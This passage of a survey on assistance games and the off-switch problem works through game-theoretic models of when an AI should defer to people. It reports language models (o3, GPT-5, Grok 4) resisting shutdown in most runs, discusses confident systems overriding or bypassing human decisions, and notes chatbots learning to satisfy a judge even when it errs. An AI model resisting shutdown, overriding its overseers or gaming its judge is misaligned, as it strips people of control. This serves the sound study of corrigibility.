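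For any θ, making two paperclips leads to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51. These are equal when θ = 51/92. By symmetry, making two staples and making one of each are equally good when θ = 41/92. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response. It now infers from two paperclips that θ is above 51/92, which raises the average to 0.78, and it still makes 90 paperclips. The teaching is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium.

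| | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Robot ignores what the person made | 51.50 |
| Person makes her favourite, robot infers θ from it | 69.00 |
| Person teaches, robot infers θ from it | 69.27 |
| Robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Nearly all the benefit comes simply from the robot watching the person. Teaching provides almost all the rest, but it adds only 0.27 because the person changes her choice for just 11% of the possible values of θ. Teaching also makes the mathematics much harder, so a modeller should work out how much it would add before including it in a model.

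The difference can be larger in other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steered a robot around a map for the first half of a game, then let it move on its own. A person who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A person who was teaching the robot also visited the other good area, even though this delayed her own reward. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, teaching led to clearly better results. The "person" was always a program, so the simulation shows what people would gain by teaching, but not whether they do teach.

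### Why the robot's belief is all it needs to remember

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can turn an assistance game into a problem with a single decision-maker, even though the game looks much harder to solve than an ordinary decision problem.

An imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule, such as "make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and otherwise make your favourite". The person applies the rule to the θ that only she knows. The coordinator sees her action, works out which values of θ would have led to it, and updates its belief about θ using Bayes' rule. It then chooses the next pair of instructions.

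The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts while part of the situation, here θ, is hidden from it. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief about θ, the coordinator faces the same future after both, so the best instructions are the same. An optimal robot can therefore act on the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering every action the person took.

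This works because the person's only private information is θ, which never changes. In a general cooperative game, each player keeps making private observations, so the coordinator would have to track every history that each player might have seen. The number of these histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

The simpler problem can still be very hard. If θ has ten possible values and the person has three actions, the coordinator chooses from 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for her at every step. Fern and colleagues show that even their version, in which the person follows one fixed rule, is in the worst case as hard as a general POMDP.

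There is also no coordinator in real life, so the players may settle on different conventions. Suppose a robot expects the reverse code, in which two staples mean that the person prefers paperclips. This code is an equilibrium too, and a pair that shares it averages 68.28, almost as good as the best pair. But if a person with θ = 0.9 uses the ordinary code with this robot, she makes two paperclips and it makes 90 staples, so they earn 10.8 instead of 82.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both sides to follow an agreed strategy is infeasible in reality.

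*Human-AI Collaboration* explains why this problem is worse in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In a zero-sum game, a system that trains against copies of itself should move towards a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. A system that learns to cooperate with copies of itself has no such guarantee, and it can do much worse with a human partner. This happened in experiments with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked.

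### An assistant that builds houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only for tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, they earn 1 point, and each incorrect placement or removal loses 1 point.

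Training the assistant with a standard trial-and-error method failed. The assistant's reward depended partly on what the player did, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero uses one neural network to predict which block belongs in each cell, what the player will do next, how promising an action is and how well the game is going. A search program then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions, trying out sequences of moves much as chess programs do. A simulated player working alone finished 71% of the house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, it finished 80% in 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

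Training an assistant this way requires a simulated player that behaves like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several kinds of simulated player with these people.

| Player, building alone | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that maximise reward | 96–97% | 100% |
| Program that imitates the recorded people | 17% | 71% |
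| Program that imitates them and plans ahead | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising programs were far too fast and predicted people's individual actions badly. One of them used a form of noisy rationality, so adding some randomness to a near-perfect player was not enough to make it resemble a human. Assistants that trained with these programs helped the other simulated players least. The best assistants had trained with players that both imitated and planned.

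In the test with people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitating human helpers, and with an expert human helper, in random order and without being told which was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others like them.

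These results show that an assistant can infer a goal well enough to be useful, even when the goal is too complicated to list. They are weaker evidence that assistance games are a better way to train assistants in general. The imitating assistant was meant to represent how companies train chatbots, but it had learned the assistant's role from only nine sessions. AssistanceZero also solves a narrower problem than the full game, because the simulated player's behaviour is fixed before the assistant starts training. The person is therefore treated as part of the environment, as in the model by Fern and colleagues.

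Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would take the place of θ. One model would play the user, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had done it. Chatbots commonly learn from people's ratings of single replies, which can reward a reply for looking good and give the chatbot little reason to ask a question first. In the proposed game, a clarifying question would be rewarded if it led to a better result several messages later. But because the reward would be the judge's verdict, the chatbot would learn to satisfy the judge even when the judge is wrong.

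### How well can a pair learn to work together?

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a repeated game. In each round, the person has a new want θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The wants can follow any sequence that isn't affected by what happens in the game.

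A strategy for the person assigns an action to each thing the person might want, and a strategy for the assistant assigns a response to each of those actions. Even small games have too many pairs of strategies to check one by one. With 20 possible wants, five actions and ten responses, there are about 10¹⁹ pairs.

Suppose a remote control has two buttons, which only send a signal to the assistant, and its user has six possible wants, all equally likely. The assistant can give three responses. Response A satisfies wants 1, 2 and 3, response B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and response C satisfies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best plan is to use one button for A and the other for B, which satisfies every want. A quicker method is to choose the response that satisfies the most wants, then the one that satisfies the most of those remaining. This method chooses C first, then A or B, and satisfies only five of the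 six wants.

In games like this, if k buttons could satisfy every want, the quick method's first k choices always satisfy at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the wants. Each choice satisfies at least 1/k of the wants that remain, so the unsatisfied share after k choices is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 25% for two buttons and 35% for ten, and it rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in all games of their type, including those in which the person's action has value of its own, each extra response still adds less as the collection grows. Using a more elaborate method, they construct learning rules with which the two players earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero.

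The person's rule is to plan for both players based on what she has wanted in the past, and to change her plan rarely. The assistant's rule is to learn from the rewards which response to each action has been working lately. These roles match the experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, in which the person led when the machine adjusted very fast. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through her actions.

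No efficient learning rule can guarantee more than 63%, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which nobody has proved or ruled out. The proof uses remote controls like the one above, but with many more buttons and wants. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to tell apart cases in which the buttons can satisfy every want from cases in which they can satisfy barely more than 63%. If a pair of learners did better than 63%, one could tell these cases apart by letting the pair play for a while and checking their score.

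This limit applies to the hardest games, and a particular assistant may do much better, as the 83% in the small example shows. The guarantee also depends on conditions that people may not meet. The person has to do a demanding calculation that no untrained user would do. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, so in practice she has to rate its work honestly each time. The guarantee can also fail if her wants depend on what happened in earlier rounds. With three wants and two signals, an opponent who picks each want after studying the players' habits can limit them to a success rate of one half, while the best fixed code would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time.

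### Making a goal clear in one move

Some games are much easier, because a single action can reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a third and the robot adds a fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one on top and one at the side, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong block loses 1 point.

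Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the tall one. If the robot assumes that she acts as if alone, a block at the side is certain under the wide goal and has a probability of one half under the tall goal, since either position would then be correct. After she places one there, its belief in the wide shape is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have put its own at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. She can't correct the robot in this step unless it initially gives the wide shape a probability above 1/3.

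A robot that expects her to teach can avoid this. Suppose she is dealing with the first robot and knows that it sometimes picks the worse option, with a noise of 1. If she places her block at the side, the robot also places its block at the side 34% of the time. If she places hers on top, it places its block at the side 88% of the time. Someone who wants the tall shape therefore averages 1.76 points by starting on top and 1.32 by starting at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape averages −0.24 points by starting on top and 0.68 by starting at the side. The better start depends on her goal, so the position of her block reveals which shape she wants. A robot that follows this reasoning concludes from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before, and completes it.

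Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning, in which the person responds to the simple robot and the better robot responds to her, gives the best possible result under two conditions. Every goal must have actions that identify it, and the person must lose nothing by taking them. The blocks example meets both conditions, because someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because the person with θ = 0.51 gives up 0.02 to teach the robot, and the Minecraft game fails the first, because no single action can identify one house among 10⁴⁰⁰.

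The result also assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly. If her choices have a noise of 1, a block at the side raises the robot's belief that she wants the wide shape from 20% to only 31%, and the robot builds the tall one. The signal works only if the noise is below about 0.37. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation and did not test them with people.

### What happens if the person is not teaching

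A robot may expect a person to be teaching it when the person is only doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether this mistake is worse than failing to recognise teaching. In one of their examples, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and at first it considers both answers equally likely. The person takes the pavement. If she is not teaching and grass is allowed, she would choose either route equally often, so the robot should still give a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed. If she is teaching and grass is allowed, she would have walked on the grass to show this. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if she was not teaching.

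They prove that, in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that wrongly expects the person to teach never does better than one that wrongly expects her not to. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is not teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher. This is because teaching by definition improves the person's payoff with a literal robot, and the robot shares that payoff. With a non-teacher, the literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, including one that expects teaching, because it is the best response to her.

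The table shows how much this can matter with the building blocks. It gives the share of wrong shapes if 20% of people want the wide shape and everyone chooses without noise.

| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 0% | 40% |
| Robot is literal | 20% | 20% |

The 40% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. The robot should expect teaching only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting teaching gives people more control, whether or not the robot's assumptions are accurate, because the robot responds more strongly to what they do. In this example, though, it also responds to choices that people didn't mean as signals. The assumption makes no difference for the paperclip robot, which makes the same items either way.

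Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 online participants who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from watching them and that the learner's points would be added to their own. When people were trying to teach, the literal robot worked out which colours were dangerous at least as well as the robot that expected teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, but theory had predicted that the robot that expected teaching would do better.

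They attribute this to people varying in how much they teach, which hurts the robot that relies more on being taught. Estimating how much each person taught did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can still lead the robot to worse conclusions about their goals. The Minecraft results fit this, since the simulated players that trained the best assistants were slightly worse at predicting people's actions than the pure imitators.

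### A shared prior and a person who knows θ

In an assistance game, the person has to know what the robot believes to predict what it will learn from her actions. She can work out its beliefs because she knows its prior. Suppose instead that the paperclip robot's designers were sure nobody has a θ above 0.6. After she makes two paperclips, the robot believes θ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The average of 0.55 is just below 5/9, so it makes 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.9 gets 51.8 instead of the 82.8 she expected. None of her three choices would lead the robot to make 90 paperclips, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

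The Minecraft assistant did not face this difficulty because its training and test houses came from the same collection. Asking players to build a bridge would be a harder test. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning rules need no prior, but only because their assistant sees how much reward each response earned.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the person sends messages and the robot interprets them. It makes explicit two of the usual assumptions, that all the parameters are common knowledge and that a single number captures how much the person values each outcome, so she can compare any two. A person who cannot say whether she prefers a safer job or a more interesting one does not fit this model, and the robot would interpret her hesitation as indifference.

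The person may also be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she thinks that θ is 0.6 and makes two paperclips, but finds out when she uses the supplies that it was really 0.4. The robot will have made 90 paperclips, for a total value of 36.8, when staples would have given 55.2. A robot that allowed for such mistakes could suggest a trial batch. In the standard game, a trial would teach her nothing about θ, because she already knows it. The experiment with real Minecraft players cannot show how much such mistakes matter, because the players could see the plan of the house.

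Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that real cases involve many people, changing goals and information missing on all sides. He added that people's mental limits restrict how much they can communicate about their goals at any one time. He regarded assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and did not think that building the AI systems of that time as solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced systems. He thought the methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough.

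One way to relax the premises is to treat a person's mistakes as unknown too. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models what the person wants and her biases as separate parameters hidden from the assistant, which helps by giving advice. This is more realistic, but the same behaviour can now have two explanations. Someone who makes two staples may prefer staples, or she may not have noticed the paperclip machine. Watching her make more staples will not settle the question if she has still not noticed the machine, so the assistant has to change something, for example by pointing out the machine and seeing whether she switches.

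## Modelling when an AI system leaves the decision to a person

An assistant can learn what a person wants by watching what she does, but this is slow. It can also propose an action and let her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models when a system does better by leaving a decision to a person than by acting on its own.

The off-switch game responds to the worry that a system with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earlier attempts to remove this incentive had at best made a system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game is instead a small assistance game, in which the system shares the person's payoff but does not know what that payoff depends on.

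### Three moves

The system moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be the value of the action to her, and let switching the system off be worth 0. She knows U, while the system can only assign probabilities to its possible values.

| System's move | If she would allow the action | If she would switch the system off |
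|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

The system's incentive to wait is the average payoff from waiting minus the better of the other two averages:

Δ = E[payoff from waiting] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over everything the system thinks U might be. Suppose the person is rational, so she allows the action if U is positive and switches the system off if U is negative. One can then prove in three steps that Δ is never below zero.

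1. If U is positive, she allows the action. Waiting earns U, which equals the payoff from acting and beats switching off.
2. If U is negative, she switches the system off. Waiting earns 0, which equals the payoff from switching off and beats acting.
3. Waiting therefore earns at least as much as either alternative for every value of U, so it also does so on average, whatever probabilities the system assigns.

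If the system thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the system is 99% sure that the action is good.

Suppose an assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable flight, and there is a 0.6 probability that the person wants the trip. Booking it is worth +10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't. Booking at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, she approves the booking if she wants the trip and refuses it if she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The best the assistant could do without her answer is 0, so the incentive to wait is 6 − 0 = 6. In decision theory, this difference is the value of information, or how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing.

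### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. She approves 80% of the good bookings and 20% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth −1.

| Situation | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never errs | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| She errs 20% of the time | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
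| She tosses a coin | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| She errs 20% of the time, and the system is certain the value is +10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

With the original uncertainty, waiting is the system's best move unless the person errs more than 43% of the time. A system that is certain of the value gains nothing from her answer and loses something whenever she errs. In this model, whether the system should defer therefore depends on how uncertain it is about what the person wants and how reliably she chooses it.

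The coin toss also shows why the modeller has to treat the person as a player. If she approves a fixed share of proposals regardless of U, waiting earns that share of E[U], which is never more than the system would get from the better of acting and switching off. Her decision would then be a chance event, like a lightning strike that cuts the power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

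The incentive to wait shrinks quickly as the system grows more confident, for example when its belief about U follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and the person never errs.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 |

In the last row, interrupting her is worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.04. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds such a penalty to the game and finds that a system with no uncertainty then never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational. People who want to keep their supervisory role should therefore avoid penalising a system for asking.

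People may also be worse at spotting bad proposals than at recognising good ones, or the reverse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by modelling a person who makes mistakes as a rational player whose payoffs are sometimes reversed. Chance decides whether the action is good or harmful and whether the person's payoffs are normal or reversed. This gives four small games, each with three moves for the system and two for the person. Their interests match in two of the games and conflict in the other two.

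Five numbers then determine the system's best move: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting when the gains lost through her mistaken refusals exceed the losses prevented by her correct ones. (The published theorem has a slip in its formula for waiting. It multiplies the average loss by the probability that she refuses a harmful action, where it needs the probability that she approves one, as in the proof.)

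If the person books every flight the assistant suggests, waiting for her approval adds nothing. Waiting is worth −2, the same as acting without her, so this assistant would do better to switch itself off.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* objects that it is unrealistic to model a person as sometimes trying to minimise her own payoff. This doesn't affect the averages, since with only two options a wrong choice has the same result whatever caused it. A bigger problem is that the five numbers are enough only if mistakes are equally likely at small and large stakes. Suppose good actions are worth 2 or 18 with equal probability, and she wrongly refuses 40% of the small ones but none of the large ones. Her overall error rate for good actions is 20%, so the formula gives them an average value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 when the system waits, but the true average is 9.6. The formula therefore understates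 the value of waiting for people who choose noisily and make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

### Hearing an answer and obeying it

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never make a decision-maker expect to do worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to this result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the comparison fails when the person's answer can be misleading.

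In one example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, she approves 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking her first is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Once e exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

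At an error rate of 2%, waiting is worth only 39.7. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still choose freely, he would get 40, because he would book even if she refused. After a refusal, there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, and the possible gains are so much larger than the possible losses that booking is still worth 2.8. Information therefore cannot make Rob worse off, but waiting in the off-switch game can, because it also means giving up the decision.

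The tolerable error rate is 43% for the flight and 1.2% for the hotel. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, some system will be confident enough not to ask. Good's theorem also assumes that the system maximises its average payoff and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A system designed to give extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems.

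Neth accepts the reply that a system should sometimes overrule an unreliable answer, provided the system's initial beliefs are reasonable. But making the system uncertain about a person's goals was supposed to spare designers from specifying those goals exactly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. Rare failures could matter a great deal if the action is irreversible. Neth borrows Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident system might carry out such a plan without asking.

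### When each side sees only part of the situation

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side has information the other lacks, and it can be a mistake for the AI system to always wait for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

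| Value of running the code | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?", she learns nothing about the code from the question. She expects an average of −1 from running the code with version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 with version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff from these two decisions is 1.

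She refuses the older code on the computer where it would work and approves it on the one where it would fail, because she is judging the average of the two programs rather than the one the assistant has. Running the older code without asking is worth +1 on average, compared with −0.5 for asking about it. The best plan is to run the older code and ask only about the newer code, which raises the overall average to 1.75.

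They would do even better if the assistant could tell her which code it had. She could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the system can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If the system knows everything she knows, it never needs to wait.

The system should sometimes ask less often when the person learns more. In a variant of the example, the person learns her full version number instead of only its first digit. The assistant's best plan then changes from always asking to asking about only one of two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the system send a short message can also reduce how often it should ask. How often a system consults people is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves them.

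Garber and colleagues argue that an AI system acting alone may be a concern even when it gives the person a higher payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out things she cares about. For example, she may want to approve every deletion on her computer, even when the assistant would have chosen correctly.

### When a person cannot compare the options

So far, a single number has represented what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* considers someone with two aims that she cannot reduce to one. Suppose sharing her calendar with colleagues would save time, worth +10, but reduce her privacy, worth −10. When she has to say yes or no, she puts a weight of between 45% and 60% on time, varying from day to day, and the rest on privacy. The value of sharing then varies between −1 and +2, and she refuses about a third of the time.

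She looks unreliable to a system that assumes she has one fixed ranking, even though she makes no mistake on any of these days. If the system is certain that sharing is worth 0.5, the average value, it gets 0.5 by sharing the calendar at once and only 0.33 by waiting. The same problem can arise with chatbots, because developers commonly train them on data from people who had to pick the better of two answers and could not say that they were unable to compare the two.

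*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proposes adding that option. If the person is rational and keeps things as they are unless a proposal is better on every count, no other move by the system beats waiting on every count. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, because no move beats sharing the calendar without asking on every count either, since sharing it saves time. The system also needs a rule to take no action when it cannot rank its moves.

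### A system that is certain, or serves someone else

A system that is uncertain what people want has a reason to ask them, but also a reason to learn about them in other ways. Once it has learned all it can, it may have no reason to let them overrule it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised against the approach of Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their model, the person's decision is the system's only source of information. A system with other sources might prefer to use those and then decide for itself.

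*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that, when people make mistakes, a system acting on its best inference of what they want can serve them better than one that obeys literally. This supports the argument that certainty does no harm if the system is right. But a system that is certain and wrong would behave the same way, and the people it overrules may be unable to tell the difference.

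Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a system may know a person's wishes perfectly and still lack a fact that the person knows. For example, an assistant booking a flight may know that its user would hate to miss her sister's birthday but not know the date, so it still has a reason to ask her before booking. The researchers advise designers to match a system's uncertainty to the evidence, because a system with too little uncertainty is hard to correct and one with too much is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

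The AI also has to be uncertain about the particular decision it is meant to leave to a person. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. It has a reason to ask about the colour, but no answer will make it reconsider the paperclips.

A system may also serve someone other than the person with the switch. Suppose the flight assistant serves a travel agency. A flight she wants is worth 10 to both her and the agency, while one she doesn't want is worth −20 to her and +5 to the agency. Booking at once earns the agency 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and waiting earns it only 6 because she refuses the unwanted flights. More uncertainty about her wishes would not make the assistant wait, because the agency gains from the booking either way. If the assistant gave more than 20% of the weight to her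 payoff and the rest to the agency's, it would count an unwanted flight as a loss and would wait. Partly shared interests can therefore be enough to make a system wait, but how much must be shared depends on what the other party stands to gain.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such failures threaten a catastrophe only under stronger assumptions. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a system thinks its plan has a 99.9% chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −1,000, so the plan is worth about 9. If people ask it to stop in 90% of disastrous cases and 1% of harmless ones, a request raises the probability of disaster to about 8%. Continuing is then worth about −73, and the system should stop. It would continue only if it badly misjudged what people want or hardly cared about it, even when they objected emphatically.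 Neth's point still applies to a system whose initial beliefs rule out the disaster, because no request could then raise the probability it gives to disaster.

Tests of whether language models accept being shut down have given mixed results. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. These results suggest that some of the resistance came from unclear requests. They don't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody had built these models to estimate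 a user's payoff and wait when unsure.

Other designs try to make a system accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. A fixed bonus for obeying is unreliable because enough unfinished tasks can outweigh it. For example, if obeying is worth 100 and finishing each task is worth 30, four tasks are worth more than obeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* therefore ranks obedience strictly first and compares tasks only between equally obedient options. Strict ranking is awkward when outcomes are uncertain. A top-ranked rule never to kill could forbid driving altogether, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. According to the paper, a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of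 this difficulty, provided that something else can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

Thornley has also proposed agents that have no preference about when they are shut down but would still try to do well in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this can make them less useful. In a simple grid game, an agent can press a button to get more time to collect coins. An agent of the kind Thornley proposes chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many extra coins it could collect in the long one.

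## Modelling one AI system that serves many people

An assistant that serves one person can adopt that person's payoff as its own. When an assistant serves a family, an office or a country, its principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) want different things, so the modeller has to choose how to combine their payoffs into one goal. People then also have a reason to mislead the system, because its goal is not quite the same as anyone's own.

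### Three people and one decision

Suppose an AI office assistant has to book one team trip, to X or to Y. Ann values X at 1 and Y at 0. Bob and Cem each value Y at 0.4 and X at 0. The assistant asks everyone to rate both trips from 0 to 1, adds up the ratings and books the trip with the higher total. If everyone rates the trips honestly, X wins by 1 to 0.8.

If Bob instead rates Y at 1, Y wins with 1.4. Bob gains 0.4, but the group's total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. He doesn't need to know what the others will say, because a higher rating for Y can only help him. The same is true of Cem, and of Ann with X. If all three exaggerate as much as they can, Y wins by 2 to 1, so an assistant designed to weigh how strongly people feel ends up taking a majority vote.

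One remedy is to charge Bob for the loss he causes the others. Ann and Cem together get 1 from X and 0.4 from Y, so they lose 0.6 if the trip switches to Y. If Bob has to pay 0.6 for a trip worth 0.4 to him, he ends up 0.2 worse off than if he had been honest. Someone who valued Y at more than 0.6 would willingly pay, and Y would then be the better trip for the group.

Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. One drawback is that Ann has to pay 0.8 for a trip worth 1 to her, even though she is honest, because the other two would have got 0.8 from Y without her. Another is that the charge fails if Bob and Cem collude. If both rate Y at 1, the trips would tie without Bob, so by the reported ratings he does the others no harm. The same is true of Cem, so they both get Y for free.

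The other remedy is to learn from what people do. Suppose the assistant ignores ratings and judges how much people want a trip by what they give up for it. To pass for someone who values Y at 1, Bob might have to spend his weekends planning it. Lying would gain him 0.4 if it took no effort, so the planning has to lower his payoff by more than 0.4 to keep him honest.

### What the theorems rule out

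Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers procedures that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that if a procedure accepts any individual rankings, places A above B whenever everyone does, and ignores how people rank C when it compares A with B, then it must be a dictatorship, which follows one fixed person's ranking.

Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. If Ann ranks the options A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Cem ranks them C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so they cannot be put in order.

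Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a similar limit for strategyproof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. If a procedure picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order, then it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

A designer can avoid each theorem by giving up one of its assumptions. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a system that collects ratings, but people can exaggerate their ratings, as Bob did. To avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the designer can limit the choice to two options, make the choice partly random, charge money, or find a setting in which people's preferences have a known shape.

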